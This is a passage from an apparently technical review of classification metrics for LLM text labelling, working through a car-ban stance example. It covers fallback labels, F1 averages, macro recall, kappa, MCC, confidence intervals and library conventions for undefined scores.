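The model's weakest assumption is that posts get the default at random. With fallback instructions like those Pramanik and colleagues used, hard texts should get the default more often than easy ones. Other research also suggests that favoured answers matter more on hard questions. *B-score* (2025) measures how much less often an LLM gives an answer when the conversation includes its earlier replies. The average difference was 0.06 for easy questions, 0.15 for hard ones, 0.27 for subjective ones and 0.41 when the LLM had to choose at random. These were general questions, so the results are only indirect evidence about stance or sentiment.

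The effect on the scores depends on which texts are hard. Suppose the car-ban classifier gives the default answer, neutral, on 380 of the 1,000 posts. The table compares three ways those posts could be selected. In the first, they are selected at random. In the second, the default replaces 80% of the labels that would have been wrong and 20% of those that would have been right. In the third, the classifier gives the default on 70% of the posts by supporters and opponents and 30% of the neutral ones, perhaps because irony makes opinions hard to spot.

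| Where the default falls | Support precision | Support recall | Support F1 | Neutral F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No default | 0.341 | 0.70 | 0.459 | 0.806 |
| Random posts | 0.341 | 0.43 | 0.382 | 0.843 |
| Mostly would-be errors | 0.675 | 0.56 | 0.612 | 0.920 |
| Mostly opinionated posts | 0.192 | 0.21 | 0.200 | 0.799 |

If the classifier falls back on neutral mainly for posts it would otherwise have got wrong, F1 rises for every class, including the rare ones. This is a sensible use of a fallback label when most posts are neutral. If it falls back on neutral mainly for opinionated posts, F1 for the rare classes drops far more than the simple model predicts, and even neutral F1 drops slightly.

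The would-be errors may also include texts on which people disagree. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 LLMs and three trained human coders apply the same instructions to texts from 14 political science studies. The LLMs disagreed with one another, and with the humans, mostly on texts where the humans also disagreed among themselves. The tasks had only two classes and the study did not measure defaults, but it suggests that some "neutral" answers counted as errors are defensible readings of an unclear text.

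Precision for the rare classes helps tell these cases apart when a researcher compares two prompts for the same model on the same posts. If the second prompt produces more neutral answers and precision for support stays the same, the extra neutral answers are no better placed than random ones. If precision rises, the model is at least dropping a larger share of its wrong support labels than of its right ones. The F1 changes that Beck and colleagues report for the German tweets combine precision with recall, so they can't show which effect the review had.

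## Averages and chance-corrected scores

Most researchers want a single score for ranking models, usually an average over the classes or a measure that corrects for what guessing would achieve. One of these scores can improve while another gets worse. When the car-ban classifier answers "neutral" on a random half of the posts, its accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.75, but the mean of its three F1 scores falls from 0.575 to 0.515.

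### Three averages of F1

*Micro F1* adds up the counts of all the classes and then applies the F1 formula:

micro F1 = 2 × all correct / (all predicted + all actual)

Every post has one reference label and gets one predicted label, so there are 1,000 of each and micro F1 is 2 × 700 / 2,000 = 0.70, the same as accuracy. Micro F1 and accuracy differ only if some posts get no predicted label. If an LLM labels 900 of the 1,000 posts and gets 650 right, its accuracy is 0.65 and its micro F1 is 1,300 / 1,900 = 0.684.

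Micro F1, like accuracy, can be high for a model that mostly predicts the dominant label. *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (Hirsch, Ceplak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a study that had relied on micro F1. The models, which were not LLMs, predicted whether a person wanted a room cooler, warmer or unchanged, and "no change" was the dominant label. On one data set, the best model that pooled data from similar people had a median micro F1 of about 0.69, while always predicting each person's most common answer scored about 0.70. For one participant, who answered "no change" 225 times out of 231, a personal model had a micro F1 of 0.97 without getting any of the other six answers right.

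*Weighted F1* multiplies each class's F1 by the prevalence of the class and adds up the results. For the car-ban classifier this is

0.8 × 0.8058 + 0.1 × 0.4590 + 0.1 × 0.4590 = 0.736

The neutral class contributes 0.645 of that total. A program that always answers "neutral" has a weighted F1 of 0.8 × 0.889 = 0.711, almost as high as the total.

*Macro F1* gives each class the same weight:

(0.806 + 0.459 + 0.459) / 3 = 0.575

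Weighted F1 and macro F1 can move in opposite directions when a prompt changes. Post, Bontempo and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Structured Meaning Representations with Aspect Classification*, had LLMs sort events in English sentences into seven classes, such as states and habits. When they added three examples of each class to the prompt for GPT-5 mini, its weighted F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.60, but its macro F1 fell from 0.49 to 0.46. Accuracy stayed at 0.56. The test had only 254 events, so neither change is strong evidence, but whether the examples appear to help depends on which average is reported.

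### The chance ceiling of macro F1

A guesser's macro F1 can't exceed one third in a three-way task, whatever the mix of classes. The proof takes three steps:

1. A guesser's expected F1 for a class is the harmonic mean of the prevalence p and the prediction rate q.
2. A harmonic mean is never larger than the ordinary average, so each F1 is at most (p + q) / 2.
3. The three prevalences add up to 1, and so do the three prediction rates. The three F1 scores therefore add up to at most 1, and their mean is at most 1/3.

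A guesser reaches the ceiling only if it uses each label exactly as often as the label occurs. On the car-ban posts, macro F1 is 0.316 for the same-rate guesser, 0.259 for the uniform guesser, and 0.061 for a program that always answers "support". The car-ban classifier scores 0.575, well above all three.

The ceiling on a random guesser's macro F1 depends on the number of classes and applies to expected scores. In the study by Hirsch and colleagues, a guesser that drew from a rough estimate of each person's answers had a median macro F1 of about 0.39 on one data set, above the three-class ceiling of about 0.33. They calculated the scores person by person, and some people never gave one of the three answers. This may explain part of the excess, because the ceiling for two classes is 0.5. The best model that pooled similar people scored only about 0.31.

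Macro F1 depends on the class mix even when its ceiling is known. With its recalls and error pattern fixed, the car-ban classifier has a macro F1 of 0.700 when the classes are equally common, 0.575 on the 80/10/10 mix and 0.397 when 95% of the posts are neutral. An evaluator who sees only the 0.397 may think the classifier barely beats guessing.

### Two formulas called macro F1

Some papers calculate a different quantity under the same name. They average the precisions and the recalls over the classes and then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. For the car-ban classifier, the mean precision is 0.544 and the mean recall is 0.70, so this version gives

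2 × 0.544 × 0.70 / (0.544 + 0.70) = 0.612

The mean of the per-class F1 scores is 0.575. Macro F1 is sometimes computed instead as the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, and Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, proved that this second formula never gives the lower score. The gap depends on how far precision and recall differ within each class, and therefore on how far the prediction rates differ from the prevalences. When the car-ban classifier labels half of the posts "neutral", its prediction rates happen to nearly match the prevalences, and both formulas give 0.515.

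The largest possible gap between the mean of the per-class F1 scores and the harmonic mean of mean precision and mean recall is 0.5 for an even number of classes and 0.5 − 1/(2n²) for an odd number n, which is 0.444 for three. The gap gets close to this maximum only when some classes have high precision and almost no recall and others have the reverse. Suppose that 9,980 of 10,000 posts are neutral, ten are support and ten are oppose. A classifier labels all 20 opinionated posts correctly but only ten of the neutral ones, and splits the other 9,970 neutral posts evenly between "support" and "oppose". It is wrong on 99.7% of the posts. Its mean F1 is 0.003, but the harmonic mean of its mean precision and mean recall is 0.446.

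The formulas can also rank two classifiers differently. In an example with 30 items in two classes, Opitz and Burst increase a classifier's bias towards the more common class. The mean of the F1 scores falls from 0.49 to 0.48, while the result of the other formula rises from 0.50 to 0.55. They recommend the mean of the F1 scores because the other formula scores heavily biased classifiers too highly.

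This ambiguity has affected at least one contest. Opitz quotes a team from 2023 that trained and validated its model without realising that the organisers calculated macro F1 from the average precision and recall. From here on, macro F1 means the mean of the per-class F1 scores.

### Macro recall, kappa and the Matthews coefficient

*Macro recall*, also called balanced accuracy, is the unweighted mean of the recalls:

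macro recall = (recall neutral + recall support + recall oppose) / 3

Macro recall, the average of the three per-class recalls, is 0.70 for the car-ban classifier. Any classifier that guesses without using the text has an expected macro recall of exactly one third, because its expected recall for each class is the rate at which it uses that label, and the three rates add up to 1.

In Opitz's betting interpretation, a bettor pays one coin to predict each post's label and receives 1/p coins for a correct prediction, where p is the prevalence of the post's class. A correct "neutral" then pays 1.25 coins and a correct "support" pays 10. Betting on the car-ban classifier's labels returns 560 × 1.25 + 140 × 10 = 2,100 coins for a stake of 1,000. A bettor who always predicts "neutral" gets back exactly the stake.

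*Cohen's kappa* compares accuracy with the accuracy of the same-rate guesser:

kappa = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Chance agreement is the sum of each class's prevalence times its prediction rate. For the car-ban classifier this is 0.8 × 0.59 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.205 = 0.513, so kappa is 0.187 / 0.487 = 0.384. The guesser gets 513 posts right, and the classifier gets 187 more right, which is 38% of the possible improvement of 487.

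The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) has the same numerator and a different denominator:

MCC = (accuracy − chance) / √[(1 − sum of p²) × (1 − sum of q²)]

Summed over the three classes, the squared prevalences come to 0.66 and the squared prediction rates to 0.432, which gives an MCC of 0.187 / 0.439 = 0.426. Perfect classification scores 1 on both measures, and guessing scores 0 on average. The two measures are equal when each class's prediction rate matches its prevalence. Otherwise, MCC is further from zero.

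Here are all six measures as the share of posts that get the default answer "neutral" (d) rises:

| | d = 0 | d = 0.5 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (micro F1) | 0.700 | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.736 | 0.751 | 0.711 |
| Macro F1 | 0.575 | 0.515 | 0.296 |
| Macro recall | 0.700 | 0.517 | 0.333 |
| Kappa | 0.384 | 0.272 | 0 |
| MCC | 0.426 | 0.272 | undefined |

Accuracy keeps rising as more posts get the default answer. Weighted F1 rises until about half of the posts get it, and stays above its starting value until more than 80% do. The other four measures fall from the start.

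These scores don't all respond the same way when the default label is rare. If "support" replaces "neutral" as the default at d = 0.5, macro recall stays at 0.517, but macro F1 falls from 0.515 to 0.366, kappa from 0.272 to 0.135, and MCC from 0.272 to 0.218.

The measures also differ when the classifier stays the same and the mix of classes changes:

| | Equal thirds | 80% neutral | 95% neutral |
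|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (micro F1) | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.700 | 0.736 | 0.788 |
| Macro F1 | 0.700 | 0.575 | 0.397 |
| Macro recall | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Kappa | 0.550 | 0.384 | 0.150 |
| MCC | 0.550 | 0.426 | 0.243 |

Accuracy is constant in this table only because the classifier has the same recall on every class. Macro recall would be constant for any classifier whose per-class recalls stay fixed. Kappa falls by almost three quarters between the first column and the last, so correcting for chance does not solve the problem of imbalance.

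### Five properties of a measure

Opitz compares the measures by five properties that researchers seem to expect from them:

- *Monotonicity*: an additional correct answer never lowers the score, and an additional error never raises it.
- *Class sensitivity*: the effect of an answer can depend on which class it concerns.
- *Class decomposability*: the score is an unweighted mean of scores for the individual classes.
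- *Prevalence invariance*: the score doesn't change when the classes become more or less common and the error pattern within each class stays the same.
- *Chance correction*: guessers can't score above a known limit that depends at most on the number of classes.

| | Monotonic | Class-sensitive | Decomposable | Prevalence-invariant | Chance limit (three classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | yes | no | no | no | none |
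| Weighted F1 | no | yes | no | no | none |
| Macro precision | yes | yes | yes | no | 1/3 |
| Macro F1 | yes | yes | yes | no | 1/3 |
| F1 of mean precision and recall | yes | yes | no | no | 1/3 |
| Macro recall | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1/3 |
| Kappa | no | yes | no | no | 0 |
| MCC | no | yes | no | no | 0 |

Only macro recall and its variants that use a geometric or harmonic mean of the recalls have all five properties. Rescaling the classes to equal size makes every measure prevalence-invariant. Accuracy then becomes macro recall, weighted F1 becomes macro F1, and kappa becomes macro recall on a different scale.

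The failures of monotonicity are odd but not always serious. The program that answers "neutral" to all 1,000 car-ban posts has a kappa of 0. If we add one more post opposing the ban and the program labels it "support", it has made another mistake, yet its kappa rises to 0.003 and its MCC becomes 0.027. This is defensible because the program has for the first time separated an opinionated post from the neutral ones.

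Weighted F1 is harder to defend. Suppose a classifier gets all 100 support posts right and all 900 others wrong, but never labels any of those 900 as support. Adding one more support post to the data, which the classifier mislabels as neutral, raises its weighted F1 from 0.1000 to 0.1004 because support, the class it does well on, now has a slightly larger weight. Opitz finds no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy.

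### One contest, several winners

The choice of measure can decide who wins. The organisers of the 2017 tweet sentiment contest ranked 37 systems by macro recall and named two joint winners. Opitz's recalculation includes these scores, out of 100, for four of the leading systems:

| Official rank | Accuracy | Macro recall | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 | Kappa | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (system A) | 65.1 | 68.1 | 65.4 | 64.5 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
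| 1 (system B) | 65.8 | 68.1 | 66.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 | 49.2 |
| 3 (system C) | 66.1 | 67.6 | 66.0 | 65.7 | 47.2 | 48.1 |
| 5 (system E) | 66.4 | 66.9 | 66.0 | 66.4 | 47.0 | 47.0 |

System E, officially fifth, has the highest accuracy and weighted F1. Its recalls are also the most even of the four systems, at 69.8, 64.0 and 66.8 for the three classes. System B has a high average recall, but its recalls are 87.8, 51.4 and 65.2, so it misses almost half of the tweets in one class. The harmonic mean of the recalls, which a weak class lowers more than it lowers the arithmetic mean, is 66.8 for system E and 65.0 for system B. Opitz suggests that someone who doesn't know what mix of classes to expect might prefer system E.

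The official order may have affected how often the systems' papers were cited. System A's paper had 555 citations and system B's had 271, even though the two systems tied and B is ahead on most measures. Opitz offers this link only as speculation, and citation counts have many other causes.

The 2017 organisers had at least chosen their measure with care. Opitz also examined 42 overview papers from five years of classification contests in the same series. Only ten (23.8%) gave a formula for their measure. About five gave a sensible argument for it, and six gave a weak one, such as saying only that the labels are imbalanced. The other 31 gave no argument or a stock phrase such as "as is standard". Macro F1 was the most common choice, and without a formula readers sometimes could not tell which version the organisers had used.

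Recent papers still cite imbalance as a reason for very different choices:

- *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026), which sorts dental X-rays into four classes, uses macro F1 as its main measure and calls it "robust to imbalance".
- *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) adds MCC because F1 does not behave adequately when the classes are imbalanced.
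- *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) prefers kappa to F1 because kappa handles imbalance robustly.
- *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out because its labels are skewed.

"Robust to imbalance" could mean that a model can't score high by always giving a default answer, or that the score stays the same when the class mix changes. Macro F1, kappa and MCC are largely robust in the first sense but not in the second.

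### The case for macro recall

Collot and colleagues defend macro recall for the purpose described earlier, choosing an LLM judge to compare models' violation rates. Their tasks have two classes. If a model's true violation rate is x, the judge will report a rate of

sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

Sensitivity is the judge's recall on violations, and specificity is its recall on acceptable responses. When the true violation rate rises by some amount, the reported rate rises by that amount times Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. Unless the judge is perfect, this shrinks the true differences between models, and a judge with a higher J preserves more of them. With two classes, macro recall equals (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J.

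One of their examples has two judges and 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% are violations:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Precision for violations | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| F1 for violations | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Macro F1 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Macro recall | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Judge B scores higher than judge A on F1, macro F1 and accuracy. But if two models violate the policy in 5% and 15% of their responses, the measured difference between them is 6.1 percentage points with judge A and only 4.9 with judge B. Collot and colleagues conclude that judge A is the better choice.

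Their argument leaves out noise. Judge A flags more responses than judge B, which makes its reported rates more variable. With equal sample sizes, the difference between these two models, measured in standard errors, is only about 2% larger under judge A than under judge B. Judge A's rates of 18% and 24% are also further from the true rates than judge B's 10% and 15%. An evaluator who wants to know how often a model misbehaves, and can't correct for the judge's errors, would do better with judge B.

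A simulation gives broader support, and it does include noise. Collot and colleagues generated 100,000 scenarios, each with three judges and five models whose violation rates lay between 1% and 50%. In each scenario they chose a judge by its score on a labelled test set, and then checked whether it was the one that ranked the models best:

| Measure used to choose | Chose the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
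|---|---|---|
| Macro recall | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 for violations | 61.7% | 0.094 |

Ranking accuracy is the share of model pairs that a judge puts in the right order. Macro recall kept its advantage when the researchers varied the test set's size and its share of violations. But they drew each judge's sensitivity and false alarm rate at random from between 0 and 1, so half of the simulated judges were worse than guessing. The differences between the measures might be smaller among judges that someone would consider using.

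Collot and colleagues say the argument extends to more than two classes, but it is weaker there. It works well for the car-ban classifier, whose errors are evenly spread. If support rises by ten percentage points at the expense of neutral, the measured rise is 5.5 points. The factor of 0.55 follows from the classifier's macro recall of 0.70, since (3 × 0.70 − 1) / 2 = 0.55.

A classifier that recognises every neutral post but assigns "support" and "oppose" at random to the others has a macro recall of (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.667, almost as high. It reports changes in the neutral share perfectly, but its reported shares would not change if half of the supporters became opponents. With three classes, macro recall determines only the average shrinkage, and the comparison a researcher cares about may shrink much more.

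### What macro recall hides

As the cancer-detection example showed, average recall can hide low precision, and this can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong classifier. Compare the car-ban classifier with a more cautious one that recognises 95% of neutral posts and 55% of each of the other two classes, and splits its errors evenly. With 95% neutral posts, they score as follows:

| | Car-ban classifier | Cautious classifier |
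|---|---|---|
| Macro recall | 0.700 | 0.683 |
| Support precision | 0.107 | 0.319 |
| Accuracy | 0.700 | 0.930 |
| Macro F1 | 0.397 | 0.592 |
| Kappa | 0.150 | 0.461 |
| MCC | 0.243 | 0.480 |

The car-ban classifier scores slightly higher on macro recall, but the cautious one scores much higher on every other measure. Someone who wants a list of supporters to write to would prefer the cautious classifier, because its list would be three times as reliable. The car-ban classifier might suit someone who can easily check each post on the list and wants to miss as few supporters as possible.

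Collot and colleagues acknowledge that a judge with higher macro recall may have lower precision, and recommend also checking the confusion matrix. They add that rare classes with few or unreliable labels can make the average unstable, because each class has the same weight.

### The case for the Matthews coefficient

*The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) argues that researchers in every scientific field should prefer MCC to accuracy and F1 for two-class problems. The main reason is that MCC is high only if a classifier does well on both classes. In one of the paper's examples, 91 of 100 people are sick, and a classifier calls everyone sick except one person, who is in fact sick. Its accuracy is 0.90 and its F1 for the sick class is 0.95, but its MCC is −0.03.

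One study compared five classifiers that detect colon cancer from gene activity, using data from 62 people. A nearest-neighbour method had the highest F1, at 0.87, but it recognised only 52% of the healthy people. Gradient boosting had the highest Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), at 0.55, and recognised 85% of the patients and 69% of the healthy people.

This is a good argument against relying on the F1 of a dominant class, but it doesn't favour MCC over macro recall, which ranks these two methods the same way (0.77 for gradient boosting and 0.72 for nearest neighbours). In *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, Chicco and Jurman (2023) go further and propose MCC as the standard for two-class problems, in place of the popular ROC AUC, which combines results over all thresholds. That dispute matters less for an LLM that returns only labels, because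 it has no threshold to vary.

If a classifier gives every item the same label, the MCC formula divides zero by zero, so the score is undefined for the models an evaluator most wants to detect. Chicco and Jurman solve this by replacing the zeros in the confusion matrix with a tiny number and letting that number approach zero, which gives an MCC of 0.

Opitz objects that MCC's denominator is hard to interpret and that it raises the scores of classifiers that use the labels unevenly, whatever the true class shares are. Suppose the three classes are equally common and a classifier has a recall of 0.517 on each, with evenly spread errors. Its kappa and MCC are both 0.275. The car-ban classifier with a neutral default on half of the posts has the same accuracy and kappa on this mix, but its MCC is 0.318 because it predicts neutral too often.

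*CARE* (2026), a study of medical predictions, reports macro recall and the geometric mean of the recalls alongside MCC to detect models that collapse into one answer. The geometric mean is 0 if a model misses one class completely. For the car-ban classifier, it would be 0.70 at d = 0, 0.47 at d = 0.5 and 0 at d = 1, whereas macro recall never falls below 0.333.

### The dispute over kappa

Kappa comes from research on how well two people agree when they label the same items. Its supporters value its scale for having a plain meaning, and Opitz considers it slightly easier to interpret than MCC. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large study of LLM judges, uses kappa as its main measure of agreement with humans and introduces the term "kappa deflation" for the difference between raw agreement and kappa. For the car-ban classifier, this difference grows from 0.32 at d = 0 to 0.80 at d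 = 1, as the classifier stops reading the posts.

The best-known objection to kappa is that it can be very low when agreement is very high. Suppose one annotator labels all 50 items "acceptable" and another gives 49 of them that label. They agree on 98% of the items, but their kappa is 0. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also reports raw agreement because in some of its settings nearly every answer to a question was "no".

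*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* replaces kappa with raw agreement, PABAK (a version of kappa adjusted for prevalence and bias) and Gwet's AC1 (which estimates chance agreement differently). PABAK and AC1 avoid the paradox, but they are poor measures of whether a classifier has learned a distinction. With three classes, PABAK is (3 × accuracy − 1) / 2, which is just accuracy on another scale. As the default share goes from 0 to 1, the car-ban classifier's PABAK rises from 0.55 to 0.70 and its AC1 from 0.61 to 0.78. Kappa's value of 0 for the constant classifier is more informative. Kappa is also more informative for the two annotators, because 50 items with almost no variation can't show whether they would agree on a violation.

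Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, show that kappa can increase while a classifier gets worse. In a three-class example, they hold the number of correct answers constant and add errors, mostly of one type. MCC falls from −0.39 to −0.49, as it should, but kappa rises from −0.10 to −0.01. They conclude that kappa is unsuitable as a general measure for comparing classifiers.

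All of the values in that example are below zero, however, so the classifier is worse than a guesser throughout. In the two-class families that Delgado and Tibau analyse, too, kappa starts to rise only after it has become negative. This is a reason not to compare very bad classifiers by kappa, but it has little bearing on a choice between two LLMs with kappas of 0.4 and 0.5. Delgado and Tibau also report that kappa's defenders consider it useful as long as one takes the label frequencies into account.

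Collot and colleagues reject kappa for another reason. They argue that it measures consistency between two annotators, while an evaluator wants accuracy against the truth, and that a correction for chance is irrelevant once the truth is known. But the reference labels in stance and sentiment tasks are human judgements and can be wrong, as the two annotators of the Luxembourgish sentences showed. A correction for chance is also useful when the truth is known, because if 80% of the posts are neutral, a classifier can reach an accuracy of 0.80 by labelling every post neutral. Collot and colleagues' objection that kappa depends on prevalence is stronger, because the same classifier can have a kappa of 0.38 on one data set and 0.15 on another.

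Opitz doesn't take a side, arguing that no measure can be perfect because any single number discards most of the confusion matrix. Much of the disagreement depends on whether the evaluator wants the score to reflect the test set's class mix. Macro recall is safer if the evaluator doesn't want that.

Opitz suggests reporting complementary measures, such as accuracy and macro recall. On the set of posts that is 95% neutral, the car-ban classifier scores 0.70 on both, and the cautious classifier scores 0.93 on accuracy and 0.683 on macro recall. The cautious classifier therefore gets far more posts right, with slightly lower average recall, but neither score shows that two thirds of its support labels are wrong.

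## Rare classes with few examples

Any of these scores can also be off by chance, especially for a rare class. In a test set of 200 posts with the car-ban mix, 160 are neutral, 20 support the ban and 20 oppose it. If the classifier finds 14 of the 20 supporting posts, its measured recall is 0.70. Its true recall on all posts of that kind could plausibly lie between 0.48 and 0.85.

### Intervals for recall

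That range is a 95% confidence interval. If researchers drew many test sets and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true recall. For a class with n items, of which the classifier finds x, Wilson's formula gives

(x + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(x(n − x)/n + 0.96)) / (n + 3.84)

With x = 14 and n = 20, this is (15.92 ± 4.45) / 23.84. Here are the intervals for a measured recall of 0.70 and different numbers of supporters:

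| Supporters in the test set | Random posts needed if 10% are supporters | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.40 to 0.89 |
| 20 | 200 | 0.48 to 0.85 |
| 50 | 500 | 0.56 to 0.81 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.60 to 0.78 |
| 400 | 4,000 | 0.65 to 0.74 |

Halving an interval's width takes about four times as many supporters. In the historical newspapers described earlier, GaMS found 33 of the 44 negative mentions and 12 of the 40 positive ones, so the intervals for recall are 0.61 to 0.85 and 0.18 to 0.45. GaMS was clearly better at recognising negative mentions, but how much better is uncertain.

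### False alarms from the dominant class

Precision and F1 also depend on how many neutral and opposed posts the classifier labels as support. In the 200-post test set, it gives that label to 41 posts. Of these, 14 are correct and 27 are false positives (24 neutral posts and 3 opposed). The 27 is an average. Each neutral or opposed post has a 15% chance of being labeled support, so the number of false positives would be between about 18 and 36 in 95% of such test sets.

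Suppose the classifier finds exactly 14 supporters each time. With 18 false alarms its precision is 14 / 32 = 0.44 and its F1 is 0.54. With 36 false alarms they fall to 0.28 and 0.40. In reality the number of supporters it finds varies too. These are approximate intervals for the 200 posts, with the size of each class held fixed:

| | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Support precision | 0.341 | 0.24 to 0.44 |
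| Support F1 | 0.459 | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Neutral F1 | 0.806 | 0.76 to 0.86 |
| Macro F1 | 0.575 | 0.50 to 0.65 |

False alarms account for about 60% of the variance in support precision and a third of the variance in support F1. Macro F1 is less certain than neutral F1 because two of the three scores it averages come from classes with 20 posts each.

### The bootstrap

F1 has no interval formula as simple as Wilson's, so researchers often use the bootstrap, which estimates how much a score would vary by resampling the test set:

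1. List the 200 posts, each with its reference label and predicted label.
2. Draw 200 posts from the list at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some posts will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate the three per-class F1 scores and macro F1 for this new set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Sort the results for each score and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

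In the ordinary bootstrap, the number of supporters varies between resamples, mostly from 12 to 28. A *stratified bootstrap* keeps the class sizes fixed by drawing 160 neutral posts, 20 supporters and 20 opponents separately. For support F1, the ordinary version should give an interval of roughly 0.30 to 0.61 and the stratified one roughly 0.34 to 0.58. The ordinary version suits a random sample of posts, because the mix of classes is partly due to chance. If the researcher chose the class sizes, the stratified version is suitable, but its interval applies only to that mix.

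A *paired bootstrap* compares two models on the same posts. Each post keeps both models' predictions when it is resampled, and step 3 calculates the difference between the models' F1 scores. The same posts tend to be hard for both models, so their scores rise and fall together across resamples. Suppose each model's support F1 has a standard error of 0.063, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.8. The margin for the difference is ±0.175 if the scores are treated as independent and ±0.078 if they are paired. A difference of 0.10 would be within the first margin but outside the second.

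The bootstrap can only reuse the posts in the test set, so it works badly when a class has very few. If there are five supporters and the classifier finds all of them, recall is 1 in every resample that contains a supporter, and the bootstrap interval runs from 1 to 1. The Wilson interval runs from 0.57 to 1. An ordinary resample may also contain no examples of a rare class. In the Slovenian part of AspectBench, where 1.2% of the items are negative, a random sample of 200 would contain two or three negative items. With two, about 13% of the resamples would have none. A stratified bootstrap avoids empty classes, but it still draws only the same two items, so it can't show how the model would do on others.

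### Several items from one author

All these intervals assume the items are independent. Posts by one author, or passages from one document, often resemble each other, so a classifier that misreads one is likely to misread the others. Twenty support posts by three campaigners therefore provide much less evidence about supporters in general than twenty by twenty different people.

Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, simulated such clustered data, using 50 to 200 clusters with 100 to 300 items each. In one three-class setting, where the largest class had 47% of the items and all the items in a cluster were strongly correlated, 95% intervals for macro F1 that ignored the clusters contained the true value only 36% to 39% of the time. When the correlation faded with the distance between items in a cluster, the intervals contained the true value 91% to 93% of the time.

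The paper's own method sums the confusion matrix counts within each cluster and estimates uncertainty from how much these totals differ between clusters. With strongly correlated items, its intervals contained the true macro F1 91% to 94% of the time. It was less reliable with only 25 clusters, and F1 was unstable when the class of interest made up 1% of the items.

Hong and colleagues also tested whether a classifier with a macro F1 of 0.774 beat a benchmark of 0.755. The classifier recognises six activities, such as walking and sitting, from phone sensors worn by 25 people. Treating every recording as independent gave a standard error of 0.004 and very strong evidence that it beat the benchmark (p < 0.001). Accounting for who wore the phone raised the standard error to 0.020 and the p-value to 0.181, leaving little evidence that it did.

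The clusters in this work are far larger than those in most text collections, and the effect is smaller when clusters are smaller. If each cluster has m equally correlated items, the variance of a simple average grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × the correlation. With four posts per author and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9, which makes intervals about 38% wider. A researcher can allow for this with a *cluster bootstrap*, which draws whole authors instead of single posts. Hong and colleagues suggest it as an improvement when there are few clusters, but they did not test it.

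### Labels the classifier never uses

With few items, a classifier may never use one of the labels. Suppose the car-ban classifier answers "neutral" whenever it would have answered "oppose". On the 200 posts it now has a precision of 136 / 159 = 0.855 for neutral and 14 / 41 = 0.341 for support. Its precision for oppose is 0 / 0, which is undefined, so the software has to follow some convention:

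| Treatment of 0/0 | Macro precision |
|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | 0.399 |
| Count it as 1 | 0.732 |
| Leave the class out of the average | 0.598 |

The original classifier found 14 of the 20 opponents and has a macro precision of 0.544. Two of the three conventions therefore give the new classifier a higher macro precision than the original, even though the new classifier found no opponents.

The *precision_recall_fscore_support* function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, offers all three. By default it counts an undefined precision as 0 and gives a warning. Users can change this with the *zero_division* setting, which also accepts 1 or "not a number". Choosing "not a number" leaves the class out of the average.

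If the software calculates F1 from counts, the F1 for oppose is 2 × 0 / (0 + 20) = 0, and no special rule for division by zero is needed. According to its current documentation, scikit-learn's *f1_score* uses this formula and treats F1 as undefined only when a class appears in neither the reference labels nor the predictions. The zero_division setting therefore doesn't affect the F1 for oppose, and macro F1 is (0.853 + 0.459 + 0) / 3 = 0.437.

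Software that calculates F1 from precision and recall can give a different answer. The R package yardstick gives a warning and leaves undefined precisions out of the average, according to its tidymodels documentation. It has done the same with F1. In a test file for the package hosted by the R Project (2024), the reference labels are a, b and c, and the predictions are a, b and b. The expected macro F1 is 5/6 (0.833), the mean of 1 for a and 2/3 for b. Counting c as 0 would give 0.556. In a newer test file from the R Project (2026), the expected macro F1 is also 5/6 in the reverse case, where a class has no items but the classifier predicts it once.

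On the car-ban posts, leaving out the "oppose" class would give the new classifier a macro F1 of 0.656, compared with 0.575 for the original, even though the new classifier finds no opponents.

A class that is missing from both the reference labels and the predictions can lower macro F1 even though the classifier made no errors on it. In an example from the documentation for scikit-learn's *classification_report*, the classifier gets two of three items in one class right, which gives that class an F1 of 0.80. The user has also listed two labels that never occur. Each counts as 0, so macro F1 drops to 0.27. Counting them as 1 is defensible, since the classifier correctly found none, but it would raise macro F1 to 0.93 without any evidence that the model can recognise those classes. Leaving them out is more sensible in this case.

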